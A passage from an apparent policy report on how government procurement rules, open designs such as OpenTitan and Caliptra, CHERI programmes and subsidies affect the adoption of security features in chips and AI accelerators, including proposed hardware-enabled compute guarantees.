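A feature's design affects whether the maker includes it in every chip. If customers can switch the feature off, those who don't want it avoid the slowdown, and *v* falls from $700 to $100. The maker would still produce a second version without the feature if doing so cost $20 million. But if the feature is part of the main chip, leaving it out may require a separate layout and set of masks. If that raised *D* to $200 million, the break-even point would be about $210, and the maker would include the $100 feature in every chip. By contrast, a maker can easily leave a sealed enclosure off a finished board. Purchasing rules are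 therefore better at spreading features that are built into the silicon and can be switched off.

atsec's *What NIAP's Latest CAVP Mapping Means for CNSA Compliance* explains that, under US cryptography rules, a product evaluated abroad needs a "CNSA-only" mode that can be switched on to get onto the US approved list. The maker can sell the same product to everyone, and buyers outside the government don't have to turn the mode on.

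The maker can also refuse to sell to the government on these terms. If it earns $15,000 on each accelerator, an order for 50,000 earns it $750 million, which justifies spending $70 million on a special model. An order for 2,000 earns it only $30 million, so the agency would have to pay for the development itself. The agency has even less leverage when accelerators are scarce, because the maker can sell the same chips to somebody else.

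### Governments as buyers of AI accelerators

Published figures give only a rough idea of how much of this market is public. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) estimates that companies owned about 80% of the computing power in its dataset of large AI systems, up from 40% in 2019. Governments and universities together owned less than 20%. The dataset is incomplete and covers installed systems, so the government share of new purchases could well be lower.

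A single public order can still be large. In October 2025 the US Department of Energy announced Solstice, a machine with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators. Most governments buy on a smaller scale. The UK government's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) sets aside £400 million for specialised chips in a new £750 million supercomputer. Even if all of that went on accelerators at $30,000 each, it would buy fewer than 20,000, which is less than 1% of the two million in the earlier example.

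An order of that size is big enough to interest a start-up but too small to make Nvidia redesign its main product. Several governments with the same specification would have more influence, mainly because the maker could spread the cost of a special model over all their orders. The June executive order tells the State Department to encourage foreign governments to adopt NIST's post-quantum algorithms, though it does not propose joint purchasing. Under the order, regulators are also due to propose by late December 2026 that covered federal contractors comply with NIST's cryptographic standards by the end of 2030. A company that had to comply might then want the same features in its own computers, so the rule could affect sales beyond the government's own purchases.

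Agencies also rent accelerators from cloud operators, who face the same choice between using one version of the hardware for all customers and keeping a separate version for government. The largest American operators already run separate regions for government customers. If an agency demands unusual hardware, an operator can install it in those regions without changing its other data centres.

### What American mandates achieved

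Among government procurement rules, FIPS 140, the US standard for cryptographic modules (the parts of products that encrypt data), has the longest record. A federal agency that decides to protect data with cryptography must use a validated module. NIST treats data encrypted by an unvalidated module as unprotected plain text. Agencies could once waive such standards, but a 2002 law ended that power, according to an earlier version of NIST's website.

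Manufacturers respond to this rule. Cisco, which makes network equipment, writes that it must meet the standard to sell to federal agencies. Chip makers also submit modules for testing. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 IUT snapshot* shows modules for Intel's Arrow Lake and Lunar Lake processors entering the testing list in January 2026, and NIST's *IUT List* (2026) includes one for AMD's Versal, a family of reprogrammable chips. Being on the list means only that a laboratory is testing the module. Arrow Lake and Lunar Lake go into ordinary desktops and laptops, so Intel evidently did not think the government needed its own processor.

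The rule fairly clearly causes makers to seek validation. Whether it causes them to add encryption is much less clear, since laptop buyers want encrypted disks and web traffic anyway. FIPS 140 mostly improved the evidence for a feature that already had a market. The lowest of the standard's four levels requires almost no physical protection. Agencies can usually buy at that level, which may be why Petrie and Aarne counted only four products at the highest one.

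The evidence also takes time to produce. In June 2024, NIST began issuing two-year interim validations for modules that had been waiting since before January 2024. Under NIST's timetable, agencies have been unable to put modules validated under the previous version of the standard into new systems since 21 September 2026. The executive order directs NIST to speed up validation. Until that happens, a maker that improves its module may have to choose between selling the improved version and the approved one.

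The Pentagon's requirement for Trusted Platform Modules applied more directly to chips. A July 2007 memorandum required Pentagon departments to buy new computers with such a module where the technology was available, and a 2014 instruction repeated the requirement with similar exceptions. The module cost no more than a few dollars, and computer makers sold much the same business machines to companies and agencies. The low *v* and substantial *D* made a single version for all buyers likely, and the module did become standard in business computers.

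The Pentagon's order was only partly responsible for the spread of the modules. Computer makers had been fitting them to business laptops for several years before 2007. Microsoft used them for disk encryption in Windows Vista, released in January 2007, then required them in most new Windows 10 computers from 2016 and for Windows 11 from 2021. Microsoft's requirements also covered home computers, which no Pentagon order did. The military rule probably made demand for the modules in business computers more dependable, while Microsoft made them nearly universal because its operating system was dominant. A purchasing rule also does not ensure that the modules are used, because they do not improve security until software uses them.

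The effect of the NSA's post-quantum deadlines will be hard to separate from other influences. The NSA (2026) repeated in October that new commercial national security systems must support the algorithms from 2027. By then, the executive order had already set dates for civilian agencies, and Otto reports that Google had set 2029 for its own switch. The NSA does not claim authority outside national security systems, though it expects that other organisations may follow its list so that their systems can work with the government's. Banks and cloud operators also have their own reasons to want post-quantum encryption, which pushes *v* towards zero or below. The purchasing rule may matter most for the root of trust, because it gives chip designers a fixed date for a component that few customers think to ask about.

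### China's approved processors

Chinese purchasing rules have had a larger effect on the market, but "secure" has a different meaning in them. In December 2023 a state testing body, the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center, published a list of "secure and reliable" processors and operating systems. The 18 processors were all from Chinese companies, including Huawei, Phytium and Loongson, with none from Intel or AMD. Under new purchasing standards, government and Communist Party bodies above the township level had to require products that had passed this evaluation.

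The evaluation reportedly gives weight to whether a company designs, develops and makes the product in China. A listed chip may therefore be independent of American suppliers without being harder to tamper with or better at protecting memory. That independence is a security feature for an agency that mainly fears an American back door, but other buyers can learn little from the list about whether a chip has the features that make it secure.

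The effect on sales is easier to see than in the American cases, because some of these processors have few buyers besides the state. Loongson's revenue fell from about 1.2 billion yuan in 2021 to about 500 million in 2023, and the company blamed much of the decline on weak government orders. State buying had evidently kept its product line going, and the company suffered badly when that buying paused. There is little sign that the rules changed the chips Intel and AMD sell elsewhere. Neither company could meet a test of Chinese origin by adding a feature, so the rules created two markets with different suppliers. The market for AI accelerators may split in the same way. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that Beijing had put AI processors from Huawei and Cambricon on an official purchasing list for the first time.

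### The Clipper chip

Federal purchasing failed to win wide adoption for the Clipper chip, which the White House announced in April 1993. Clipper encrypted telephone calls with a strong cipher, but each chip had its own permanent key, and two government agencies each held half of it. At the start of each call, the chip sent that call's key, encrypted with the permanent key. Investigators with legal authority could obtain the two halves, decrypt the call's key and listen.

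The administration planned to create a market for the Clipper chip through government orders rather than make it compulsory. It hoped private buyers would choose the same equipment because it would be cheap, available and compatible with the government's. AT&T put the chip in a device that encrypted calls from an ordinary telephone, and the Justice Department ordered about 9,000 of these devices. NIST made the system a voluntary federal standard in 1994.

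There was little private demand. In the terms used above, *v* included more than parts and lost speed, because many customers would have paid extra to avoid the chip. Foreign customers had no reason to buy a telephone whose calls the US government could decrypt, and anybody with a computer could get free encryption software without a back door. AT&T kept selling versions with other ciphers, so government orders added a version to its range without changing the others.

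Clipper also had a technical weakness. Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed in 1994 that only a 16-bit checksum protected the extra block. A user could try about 65,000 random values to find a false block that another Clipper chip would accept, and then make an encrypted call that investigators could not unlock. The government had abandoned the plan by the end of 1996. Blaze's discovery damaged confidence, but it cannot be the main reason the plan failed, because businesses and civil liberties groups had objected to the back door from the start.

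An agency that buys accelerators with location verification would face part of the same problem. It could easily install them in its own data centres, but other customers would have no reason to buy them, and some would pay to avoid them. The comparison is imperfect because a location check need not reveal anything a customer computes, though a suspicious foreign buyer would still have to be persuaded of that.

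### First customers for CHERI

CHERI, the processor design that stops programs from misusing memory, is a better candidate for government buying because it protects the buyer. But chip makers and customers are waiting for each other. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Infosecurity Magazine's *CHERI Security Hardware Program Essential to UK Security, Says Government*, "The market is not asking for it and the vendors are not producing it."

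After putting £80 million into research on CHERI, alongside £200 million from industry, the British government began trying to build demand for it in May 2025. *CHERI technology for cyber security* (2025), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, announced a programme to find the first customers, with up to £1.5 million for an organisation to run it, and a competition worth up to £3 million for companies developing CHERI chips. The department would work with prospective customers to define their acceptance criteria (what a CHERI product has to do before they will adopt it) and then try to remove obstacles to adoption.

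Acceptance criteria take little effort to write and could be very useful. A chip designer who knows that a telecoms company will accept a 5% slowdown but needs a particular operating system can decide whether to develop the chip. Without firm orders, though, the designer knows only that somebody might buy it. The sums involved are also small compared with the cost of developing a phone processor. They make more sense for simple embedded chips, which RSM UK expected to adopt CHERI first.

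The UK AI Hardware Plan of June 2026 has far more purchasing power, but its largest purchases have other aims. They are for "novel, high-performance inference chips", which run trained AI models. Of the £400 million for chips, £150 million is an advance promise to buy. The plan praises CHERI and says government can set security expectations for the systems it procures, but the money specifically for hardware security is in a separate £18 million research programme. The government could give bidders credit for memory protection or attestation when it awards the remaining £250 million for chips. Strictly requiring these features would be riskier, because British start-ups with unproven chips may struggle to meet performance and security targets at once, and the government also wants these companies to grow.

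A strict rule is most likely in defence. According to the plan, some defence uses have exacting requirements for national control and assurance. Because a defence ministry buys few processors, it may have to accept a special model at a high price. The purchase can still be worthwhile if the aim is to protect the ministry's own systems, but it will do less to get CHERI into other organisations' systems.

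### Attestation and tamper protection

For AI accelerators, American agencies could begin by requiring confidential computing and remote attestation, which Nvidia already sells. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, observe that demand for better protection of models and data has driven chip makers to add confidential computing. Requiring it would add almost nothing to the cost of the chips. The rule would mainly affect cloud operators, who would have to offer the protection to federal customers and configure it well. The performance tests on Nvidia's B200 suggest that contracts should cover configuration too, since software settings caused most of the lost speed.

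The obstacle is the lack of a standard that a contract can cite. FIPS 140 covers only the module that encrypts data, so an accelerator could contain a validated module and still attest to very little. The B300 machine described earlier would satisfy a contract that required only "support for remote attestation", even though it attests to its accelerators but not to the program managing the links between them. A better contract would list every component whose software the attestation must cover, and specify who may hold the signing keys and what happens if someone steals one.

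A 2026 newsletter from Corsec, a certification consultancy, lists an initial public draft from NIST on confidential computing for cloud workloads. The draft belongs to a series of reports that explain technology and give guidance, but a purchasing rule needs requirements that a product can pass or fail. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and NIST work with industry to create new technical standards for high-security AI data centres. Once those standards exist, agencies could use them as a purchasing specification.

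Tamper protection is further off. Agencies can already ask for FIPS 140's highest level, but nobody yet sells an accelerator enclosure that meets it. If agencies set a deadline now, they would have to grant many waivers. An agency could instead pay for a small first batch, for use in data centres that hold the most valuable models.

Such enclosures would probably stay in those data centres. They would be easy to leave off chips for other customers, and if those customers would not pay for them, fitting them to 950,000 chips would cost the chip maker $285 million even at $300 each, the low end of what Petrie and Aarne thought developers might tolerate. Government purchasing could therefore protect a government's own accelerators without protecting exported ones, which smugglers might divert.

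## Reference implementations and open designs

A government that buys too few chips to change a manufacturer's plans can still try to make security cheaper to add. One way is to support a reference implementation for vendors to copy, as Brundage and co-authors suggested in 2018. Several open designs have since been manufactured as chips, so there is now some evidence of who copies them and why.

### What vendors can copy

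The core of an open design is the circuit description, a text like a computer program that specifies what each part of the circuit does at every tick of the clock. Design tools turn it into a layout for the foundry. A vendor also needs firmware to run on the circuit, documentation for connecting it to the rest of the chip, and a licence to sell the result. OpenTitan and Caliptra, the two best-known open roots of trust, both use the Apache 2.0 licence, which companies can use without paying a fee or disclosing the rest of their chip. Contributors also license their own patents, but other patents might still apply, and vendors bear that risk.

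Tests matter just as much, because a mistake in finished silicon can require new masks and months of delay. Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) reports that OpenTitan's tests cover more than 90% of both the code and the intended functions, and more than 40,000 tests run every night. A company that copied only the circuit description would have to build much of this test suite itself before it could trust the design.

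A reference implementation mainly lowers *F*, the one-time cost in the premium formula *F*/*N* + *a* + *sP*. Suppose it cuts the development cost in the earlier example from $50 million to $10 million, which still has to cover integration, testing and certification. For a maker that sells 20,000 chips, the premium falls by $2,000 per chip, from $3,200 to $1,200. For one that sells two million, it falls by only $20, from $725 to $705. Small vendors and newcomers therefore gain most. They also take less risk, because someone else has already shown that the design works.

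An open design still adds silicon and reduces speed, though both effects are tiny for a root of trust. CHIPS Alliance (2024), the industry group that hosts Caliptra's code, puts Caliptra's area at about a quarter of a square millimetre, or 0.03% of the main chip in an Nvidia H100. At $20,000 per wafer, that area costs about seven cents. Caliptra starts up in less than 200 milliseconds, and its processor then sits idle until another part of the chip sends a request.

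Integrating a design costs more than the design itself, because each vendor still has to add the foundry's own components, analogue circuits and physical defences, load the keys in the factory and get the chip certified. For confidential computing or CHERI, the largest part of the premium comes from lost speed, which a free design would not reduce.

### OpenTitan

Google's *Fabrication begins for production OpenTitan silicon* (2025) explains why the company started OpenTitan. Google began shipping devices with roots of trust bought from suppliers in 2009. By 2014 it had concluded that it needed its own, because suppliers gave it little or no access to their source code and their parts were becoming a poor fit for its products in size, function and cost. In 2018 it launched OpenTitan with lowRISC, a non-profit company in Cambridge, England. Other partners include the Taiwanese chip maker Nuvoton,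 the drive makers Seagate and Western Digital, and the university ETH Zurich.

OpenTitan took about eight years to become a product. According to the project's timeline, the team froze the circuit description in June 2023 and had validated chips in February 2024. Nuvoton started production a year later, and in March 2026 Google announced that Chromebooks containing the chip were on sale. Google expected to start using it in its data centres later that year.

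Demand for the chip clearly came before the open design. Nuvoton (2024) described the chip as an evolution of Google's existing Chromebook security chip, so these laptops already had this kind of protection before OpenTitan. OpenTitan made the design available to companies without Google's budget, and a few have begun to use it. Rivos, a start-up that designs data-centre chips, announced in October 2025 that it had loaded secrets into a root of trust based on Darjeeling, a version of OpenTitan that goes inside a larger chip. lowRISC's *OpenTitan project kicks off the Peppermint integrated root-of-trust for area-constrained SoCs* (2026) announced a version for wearable devices, developed with the company Sesame AI. These projects are better evidence than the Chromebooks that a free design can itself cause adoption, but they are at an early stage.

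Government purchasing rules also influence the design. The first OpenTitan chip can check its start-up software with a post-quantum signature scheme called SLH-DSA, which is not on the NSA's CNSA 2.0 list. lowRISC's *OpenTitan Earl Grey 2 to support CHERI and PQC* (2026) describes a successor that will be compatible with the list. Design work on the successor will continue into the first half of 2027, so it will miss the NSA's purchasing deadline of 1 January 2027.

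### Caliptra

Caliptra is built into a larger chip, such as a processor, an AI accelerator or a drive controller. The OpenTitan chip in Chromebooks is a separate component, so someone with physical access can more easily intercept the signals between it and the chip it protects.

AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia established Caliptra in 2022. According to SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra*, written soon after the launch, Microsoft and Google seem to have wanted different roots of trust in their own and their suppliers' chips, and AMD brought them together on one design. AMD had good reason to do this, because different specifications from two large customers could have forced it to make two versions of each server chip, with the same extra cost *D* that discourages makers from producing a special model for a government. SemiAnalysis also concluded from conversations with engineers that Microsoft and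 Google would require Caliptra in all the processors, network chips and storage controllers supplied to their data centres. This would work like a government purchasing rule, but with buyers so large that few suppliers could ignore it.

The founders wanted every supplier to use the same core. Vendors are supposed to adopt it unmodified and may not run a private version of its firmware. Bryan Kelly of Microsoft argued at the time that security components weaken as companies add other functions to them. Version 2.0, released in 2025, added a separate microcontroller for the vendor's own firmware, so vendors can customise their products without changing the core. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025) explains that anyone can use the design or contribute to it, but the four founders settle major technical questions by a three-quarters vote, so any three can overrule the fourth.

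Despite this backing, public evidence of shipped products is limited. Google and Microsoft committed to putting Caliptra in the cloud chips they design themselves, initially aiming for 2024, and AMD committed to it for server chips. Nvidia, whose accelerators matter most for AI, contributes to the specification but is not listed among the companies committed to using it. *Caliptra 2.1*, by Microsoft's Bryankel (2025), mentions "broad adoption" but names no products.

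Axiado offers Caliptra 1.0 as an option in its server security chips, and ServeTheHome reports that ASPEED included Caliptra in the AST2700, a chip for managing servers. Lattice Semiconductor's *AST1840* (2026) announced another management chip with Caliptra, developed jointly with ASPEED. The design has therefore spread beyond the companies that founded the project. But these suppliers sell into the data-centre market that Microsoft and Google dominate, and they may be adding Caliptra because their largest customers want it.

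Microsoft also equipped every new server in its Azure cloud with a module that protects encryption keys. According to Microsoft's *Enforcing trust and transparency*, the company then published the module's firmware and announced plans to open more of the design. Here too, a large company funded the work for its own use before others could copy it.

Caliptra suits a cloud operator that guards its own buildings. It does not cover attacks that involve opening the chip's package, and it strongly recommends but does not require that vendors defend against attackers who measure the chip's power use or disturb its voltage. A regulator who distrusts the chip's owner would need stronger protection against physical attacks.

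### From Morello to small CHERI chips

In 2022, Arm began distributing prototype boards for Morello, its CHERI processor, under a research programme funded by the British government and industry. Morello showed that CHERI could work on a fast, modern processor, and it gave programmers hardware to test their software on. But it was more a demonstration than a reference implementation, because Arm kept the circuit design proprietary and other chip makers could not simply copy it. No large buyer asked Arm to turn Morello into a product.

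The CHERI designs that vendors can copy are much smaller. They use RISC-V, a processor instruction set that anyone may adopt without a licence fee. One of them, CHERIoT, originated at Microsoft and adapts CHERI to microcontrollers. lowRISC offers it in Ibex, a small open processor, and developers have been able to try it on the Sonata board since 2023.

Ibex is also the processor inside OpenTitan, and lowRISC plans to include CHERI as an option in the next OpenTitan chip. lowRISC says that more than half of the vulnerabilities that attackers now find with AI involve memory errors. Meignan--Masson and colleagues found a much lower share, 6.4%, in open-source databases, but the two figures cover different software. lowRISC acknowledges that a root of trust runs little software and that its developers test it heavily, so CHERI has less to fix there than in most programs.

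The plan could still help with the problem of chip makers and programmers waiting for each other. Customers want the root of trust anyway, and a newer manufacturing process and a more compact design should keep the chip about the same size. If the new chip sells as well as its predecessor has, CHERI would reach ordinary laptops without anyone having to order it. However, customers with certified software can leave the option off, and many probably will.

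These three cases suggest that a published design spreads when a large buyer already wants the feature, though they are too few to prove it. CHERI's best route may be to join a design that has such a buyer. Free designs may attract more small vendors as they mature, but a government that pays for a reference implementation should probably find a first customer before the design is finished.

### A guarantee processor for AI accelerators

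Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees do not yet have such a customer. The proposal, based on a concept by David Dalrymple, would seal each AI accelerator in an enclosure with a second chip called a guarantee processor. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned the main studies of it.

In the design Petrie and colleagues describe, the guarantee processor would sit between the accelerator and the outside world and could read all data and instructions going in and out. During a training run, it could count the accelerator's operations, add them to the counts from other guarantee processors over encrypted links, and sign a statement that the total stayed below an agreed limit. A foreign government could check the signature without learning anything else about the model. The guarantee processor could also enforce a rule by blocking the accelerator. Depending on the setup, either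 the chip's owner or a group of states acting together could change the rules.

If someone broke into the enclosure, a separate circuit would erase the signing keys. It could also ruin the accelerator by blowing microscopic fuses inside it. Petrie and colleagues keep this circuit apart from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely, which should ease some buyers' fear of a kill switch.

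*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) sets 25 design goals. Several concern trust, requiring a design that is open to inspection, free of back doors and updatable only with the approval of parties named in advance. Others are meant to keep the burden on AI developers low, so the hardware should fit standard racks and cooling systems, barely slow the links between chips and rarely raise false alarms. To check past use, inspectors only need to be able to see signs of tampering. A promise about future use also requires the hardware to disable the accelerator if someone tampers with it, because otherwise an owner who no longer cared about being caught could break the seal and keep using the accelerator.

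Caliptra could supply part of such a system, since it already gives a chip an identity and signs statements about the chip's firmware. But the guarantee processor's main function is to monitor what the accelerator computes after start-up, and Caliptra does not do this. Petrie and Aarne consider several places to put that function.

| Location | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| In the accelerator's main chip or on its circuit board | Hardest to remove or bypass, especially in the main chip | Needs the manufacturer's help and years of preparation |
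| In a replacement network card or management controller, or in a spare slot | Can be added to existing machines | Easier to separate from the accelerator |
| In new firmware for processors already in the accelerator | Needs no new hardware | Relies on existing security; outsiders cannot easily audit a proprietary chip |

They favour the network card as a starting point for third parties. If the guarantee processor controls the accelerator's data path, it can check the data passing through it without trusting the accelerator.

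Only a small part of the proposal exists as working hardware. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures an accelerator's power use from outside. Such a device can show roughly how hard a chip is working, but power readings alone are weak evidence of what the chip is computing. They list four projects still to be done: the enclosure, the guarantee processor, an accurate record of the computation, and automatic checking of that record.

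### How long it would take

Petrie and Aarne wanted the system ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the data centres planned for the rest of the decade. Their own estimates suggest that this date is unachievable for new chips. They estimate that adding the hardware to all leading accelerator designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would remain useful for developing the most advanced AI for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If a manufacturer began in December 2026, the whole process would take 3.7 to 7.9 years and end between mid-2030 and late 2034.

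Other estimates are one to three years for adding an enclosure and secure processor to existing chips or servers, and two to five years for new chips to replace nearly all the old ones. All these figures are rough, and the replacement times also depend on how fast companies keep buying. Old accelerators soon stop mattering when each new generation adds far more computing power than all the previous ones, but they would matter for longer if that growth slowed.

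Adding hardware to existing chips is faster than waiting for them to wear out or become obsolete. But someone has to reach each machine, fit the device and check that nobody has already tampered with the accelerator. Owners who have smuggled their chips are unlikely to allow this. A rule that applied at the factory would work better with these owners, although it would not cover the chips they already have.

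### Shared flaws

If many vendors copy one design, they also copy its mistakes. If four vendors each develop their own root of trust, and each design independently has a 10% chance of a serious flaw, the chance that all four are flawed is only 0.01%. If they share one design with the same 10% chance, the chance that all four vendors' chips are flawed is also 10%. Better testing of the shared design might lower that to 3%, which would make the average chip safer than with separate designs, but a flaw in all four vendors' chips would still be far more likely.

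A smuggler, however, can choose which chips to buy. With four separate designs, there is a 34% chance that at least one has a serious flaw, and the smuggler can look for that model. A single, thoroughly tested design may therefore be better for enforcing export rules, even though variety protects the world's data centres from all failing at once.

The case for sharing a design depends on whether people test it, and people have tested OpenTitan. Fraunhofer AISEC's *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust* describes attacks on trial and production chips. The German laboratory etched and milled away the packaging, fired lasers at the circuits to cause errors, and looked for signals that might leak secret keys. It worked with Google and lowRISC and identified vulnerabilities and ways to harden the design. The test tools are public, so other laboratories can repeat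 the work. Outside firms use mathematical methods to check parts of Caliptra's design, and Caspia Technologies (2026), which sells security verification software, has done its own audit.

When testers find a flaw in the firmware, one repair can protect every vendor's customers if each vendor distributes it. A flaw in the circuit is much worse because a repair helps only chips made afterwards, and the older ones may stay in use for years.

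### Open designs and closed factories

An open design also does not prove that a finished chip matches it. A buyer who reads all of OpenTitan's circuit description still has to trust Nuvoton and everyone else who handled the chip. Some parts usually remain closed too, because foundries and other suppliers keep their components confidential. Even Baochip-1x, a new chip for high-assurance uses, is only "mostly open" (Posch 2026, *Baochip-1x*).

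An open design still helps, because inspectors can compare a finished chip with it. It also lets a government that distrusts Nuvoton have another company make the chip. The government would have to trust that company instead, but it could choose one under its own jurisdiction.

### Who maintains the design

After a design is published, engineers still have to repair flaws, keep the tests running and add new algorithms. Soon after OpenTitan's first production chip reached shops, the project's partners published plans for a successor with more post-quantum cryptography. If the weaknesses Anthropic reported in ML-KEM and ML-DSA lead to new standards, someone will have to change both OpenTitan and Caliptra again.

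So far, the companies that use these designs have had good reason to help maintain them. CHIPS Alliance (2026) lists lowRISC, Google and Microsoft among those improving the tests for Caliptra 2.2, and lowRISC has introduced new membership tiers for OpenTitan. If Google lost interest, the licence would let others continue OpenTitan, but they would have to pay for the engineers themselves, and smaller vendors might each wait for another to do so.

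Hardware-enabled guarantees would be harder to maintain in this way, because a chip maker would have little commercial reason to keep repairing a device that restricts its own customers. Whoever pays for the first version would probably also have to pay to maintain it for as long as the accelerators are in use.

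## Subsidies, tax credits and purchase commitments

A government can also pay part of the cost premium, by giving money to researchers, to a maker starting production, to the seller of each chip or to the buyers. These payments affect different parts of the formula *F*/*N* + *a* + *sP*, so a payment that helps with one security feature may do nothing for another.

### What each payment covers

| Money for | What it offsets | How long it has to last | Main risk |
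|---|---|---|---|
| Research | The early part of *F*, and sometimes *a* and *s* in later designs | Until a design works | Nobody turns the design into a product |
| A first production run | The rest of *F*: masks, testing, certification | One run | Too few customers follow |
| Each unit sold | *a* and *sP* | As long as buyers value the feature below its cost | The government pays for sales that would have happened anyway |
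| Buyers | *a*, *sP* and the cost of adapting software | Once for software, otherwise indefinitely | The seller raises its price |

A tax credit is a subsidy that a company claims by paying less tax. A 20% credit on $50 million of development spending is worth $10 million. That is $500 per chip for a maker that sells 20,000 chips and $5 per chip for one that sells two million. Officials do not have to choose between projects, but they must define security spending tightly enough that companies cannot relabel ordinary engineering as security work. A start-up without profits gets nothing unless the government pays the credit in cash.

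The right payment also depends on why the market failed. *Regulating Digital Security by Design* reports four explanations from interviews with people in Britain's CHERI programme. Chip makers and programmers wait for each other, new hardware takes longer to develop than makers of software and devices plan for, companies treat security as a cost to minimise, and users bear most of the losses when security fails. A one-off payment can get chip makers and programmers to stop waiting for each other, or fund a company through a long hardware project. It does little about companies' reluctance to spend on security or about who bears the losses.

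### How large a subsidy to pay

A buyer turns down a feature when the premium exceeds *b*, the buyer's own benefit. The smallest subsidy that changes the decision is

subsidy = premium − *b*,

and paying it makes society better off only if

premium − *b* < *e*,

where *e* is the external benefit. The accelerator in the earlier example, with a premium of $725, a private benefit of $500 and an external benefit of $400, needs a subsidy of $225, which is worth paying. If the private benefit were only $300, the subsidy would have to be $425, and society would lose $25 on every chip.

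However, buyers differ, and a government rarely knows what each would pay. Suppose the secure accelerator already sells at a premium of $725, and its private benefit ranges evenly from $0 to $1,000 across buyers. The 27.5% of buyers whose benefit exceeds $725 buy it. A $300 subsidy cuts the premium to $425 and raises adoption to 57.5%, but the government also pays those who would have bought it anyway. For every 1,000 potential buyers, it pays $300 to 575 of them, or $172,500 in total, and gains 300 adopters, so each added adopter costs $575.

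In this example, each added adopter costs $275 plus the subsidy, so smaller subsidies add more adopters per dollar spent. A $100 subsidy adds fewer adopters than a larger one, but each costs $375.

The subsidy can benefit society even though it costs taxpayers $575 per added adopter and the external benefit is $400, because much of the $575 only moves money from taxpayers to chip buyers. The added adopters value the feature at $150 less than its cost on average, and other people gain $400, so society gains $250 per added adopter before counting the economic cost of raising taxes. If each dollar of tax costs the economy an extra 25 cents, the $575 costs an extra $144 and the gain falls to $106. The best subsidy would then be about $220, compared with $400, the whole external benefit, if raising taxes had no extra cost.

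The external benefit may shrink once companies have the secure hardware. Lam and Seifert (2023), in *Harnessing Market Incentives to Improve Cybersecurity Outcomes for Firms and Consumers*, used game theory to model companies that hold customers' data. In their model, better-protected companies share that data more widely because their security makes sharing it less risky. The model also shows companies adopting too little secure hardware when customers respond weakly to price differences, but when price competition is strong, some adopt more than is worthwhile for society, and a subsidy would add to the waste.

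### Paying fewer buyers, or paying once

If the government could pay only the buyers who would otherwise decline secure chips, each added adopter would cost $300 instead of $575. It cannot identify these buyers, but it can restrict the subsidy to groups that seldom buy secure chips, such as hospitals or small companies. A rule that excluded half of the existing adopters would reduce the cost to about $438 per added adopter. The government could also pay only for purchases above last year's level, though a buyer that expects such a rule may delay this year's order.

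Paying for the first production run can be far cheaper. Suppose nobody has developed the secure accelerator yet and there are two million potential buyers with the same range of benefits. Development costs $50 million, and parts and lost speed cost $700 per chip. The maker earns most by setting a price that brings the total premium to $850. 300,000 buyers then accept, and the maker earns $150 on each, for a total of $45 million. That is $5 million less than the development costs, so the maker leaves the feature out.

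A grant of slightly more than $5 million would then produce 300,000 adopters, at a cost to the government of about $17 per adopter. Alternatively, the government could pay the full $50 million on condition that the maker charges no more than its remaining costs. The premium would fall to $700 and 600,000 buyers would accept it, at a cost to the government of about $83 per adopter. To negotiate either deal, officials need to know the maker's costs, which the maker has an incentive to overstate.

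A one-time payment works only if many buyers value the feature at more than its running cost. Location verification gives buyers almost no benefit, so a government that relied on subsidies would have to pay for every chip.

### Britain's money for CHERI

Digital Security by Design, the programme that paid for the Morello board, is the best-documented public attempt to bring a secure chip to market. It ran from 2019 to 2025. UKRI, the public research agency in charge, puts the final budget at £83.5 million from government and £270 million from industry.

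RSM UK, which also wrote the 2024 adoption study, evaluated the programme in UKRI's *Final Impact Evaluation Report* (2025). It judged the programme a success against its original objectives for activities and outputs. The projects produced three prototype boards and more than 31 pieces of software and tools, and the programme created 405 jobs against a target of 100. But in July 2025 no product on the market used the technology, so the programme had not yet reduced cyber attacks.

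Arm was originally meant to put CHERI into a reference design, from which it would spread to the main mobile operating systems. RSM UK now considers this unlikely in the medium term. Small RISC-V boards, which the programme added later, offered a more practical route. Three companies had announced CHERI processors for 2025, though in October 2026 Meignan--Masson and colleagues still described CHERI as confined to research hardware. Codasip developed its CHERI design because a customer asked for it.

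Industry contributed more than £3 for every £1 of public money, but this ratio is hard to interpret. Of the £238 million that RSM UK counted at the time of the evaluation, nearly £132 million was related spending outside the funded projects, mostly by large companies such as Google and Microsoft, which might have spent some of it anyway. RSM UK and UKRI agreed at the outset that they could not construct a comparison group, so the evaluation cannot show how much difference the public money made.

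Later funding moved closer to production. In May 2025, the British government offered up to £3 million for CHERI chips. Twelve days later, a larger competition opened, with up to £10 million according to Cyber Exchange's *Contracts for Innovation* (2025). It may have absorbed the smaller one. Innovate UK's *Contracts for Innovation* (2025) limited a project's costs to £1.5 million in a first stage that had to finish by March 2026, and £3.5 million in a second that has to finish by March 2028. The government can stop a bad project after the first stage, which limits its losses.

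The awards, announced in November 2025, exceeded the advertised sum. According to UKRI's *£21 million backing for technology to stop cyberattackers*, three developers shared almost £15 million, close to the maximum of £5 million each. EnSilica is developing a networking microcontroller for vehicles and factories, SCI Semiconductor is developing a processor for critical infrastructure, and lowRISC is preparing a larger CHERI processor core that can run Linux. Another £6.1 million went to five projects for software and tools, including CHERI support for Zephyr, an operating system for small devices. Funding both chips and software addresses the standoff between chip makers and programmers. The CHERI Alliance, an industry group, expects two commercial chips to result.

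The government also still funds research and support. UKERC's *UKRI Translation* (2026) lists a £7.7 million grant for a centre to commercialise CHERI. In December 2026, the Cabinet Office's *Over £300 million of investment delivered in six months to reindustrialise Britain* (2026) announced a Secure Hardware Lab, which lowRISC will run under the £18 million hardware security programme.

### DARPA and the chip subsidies

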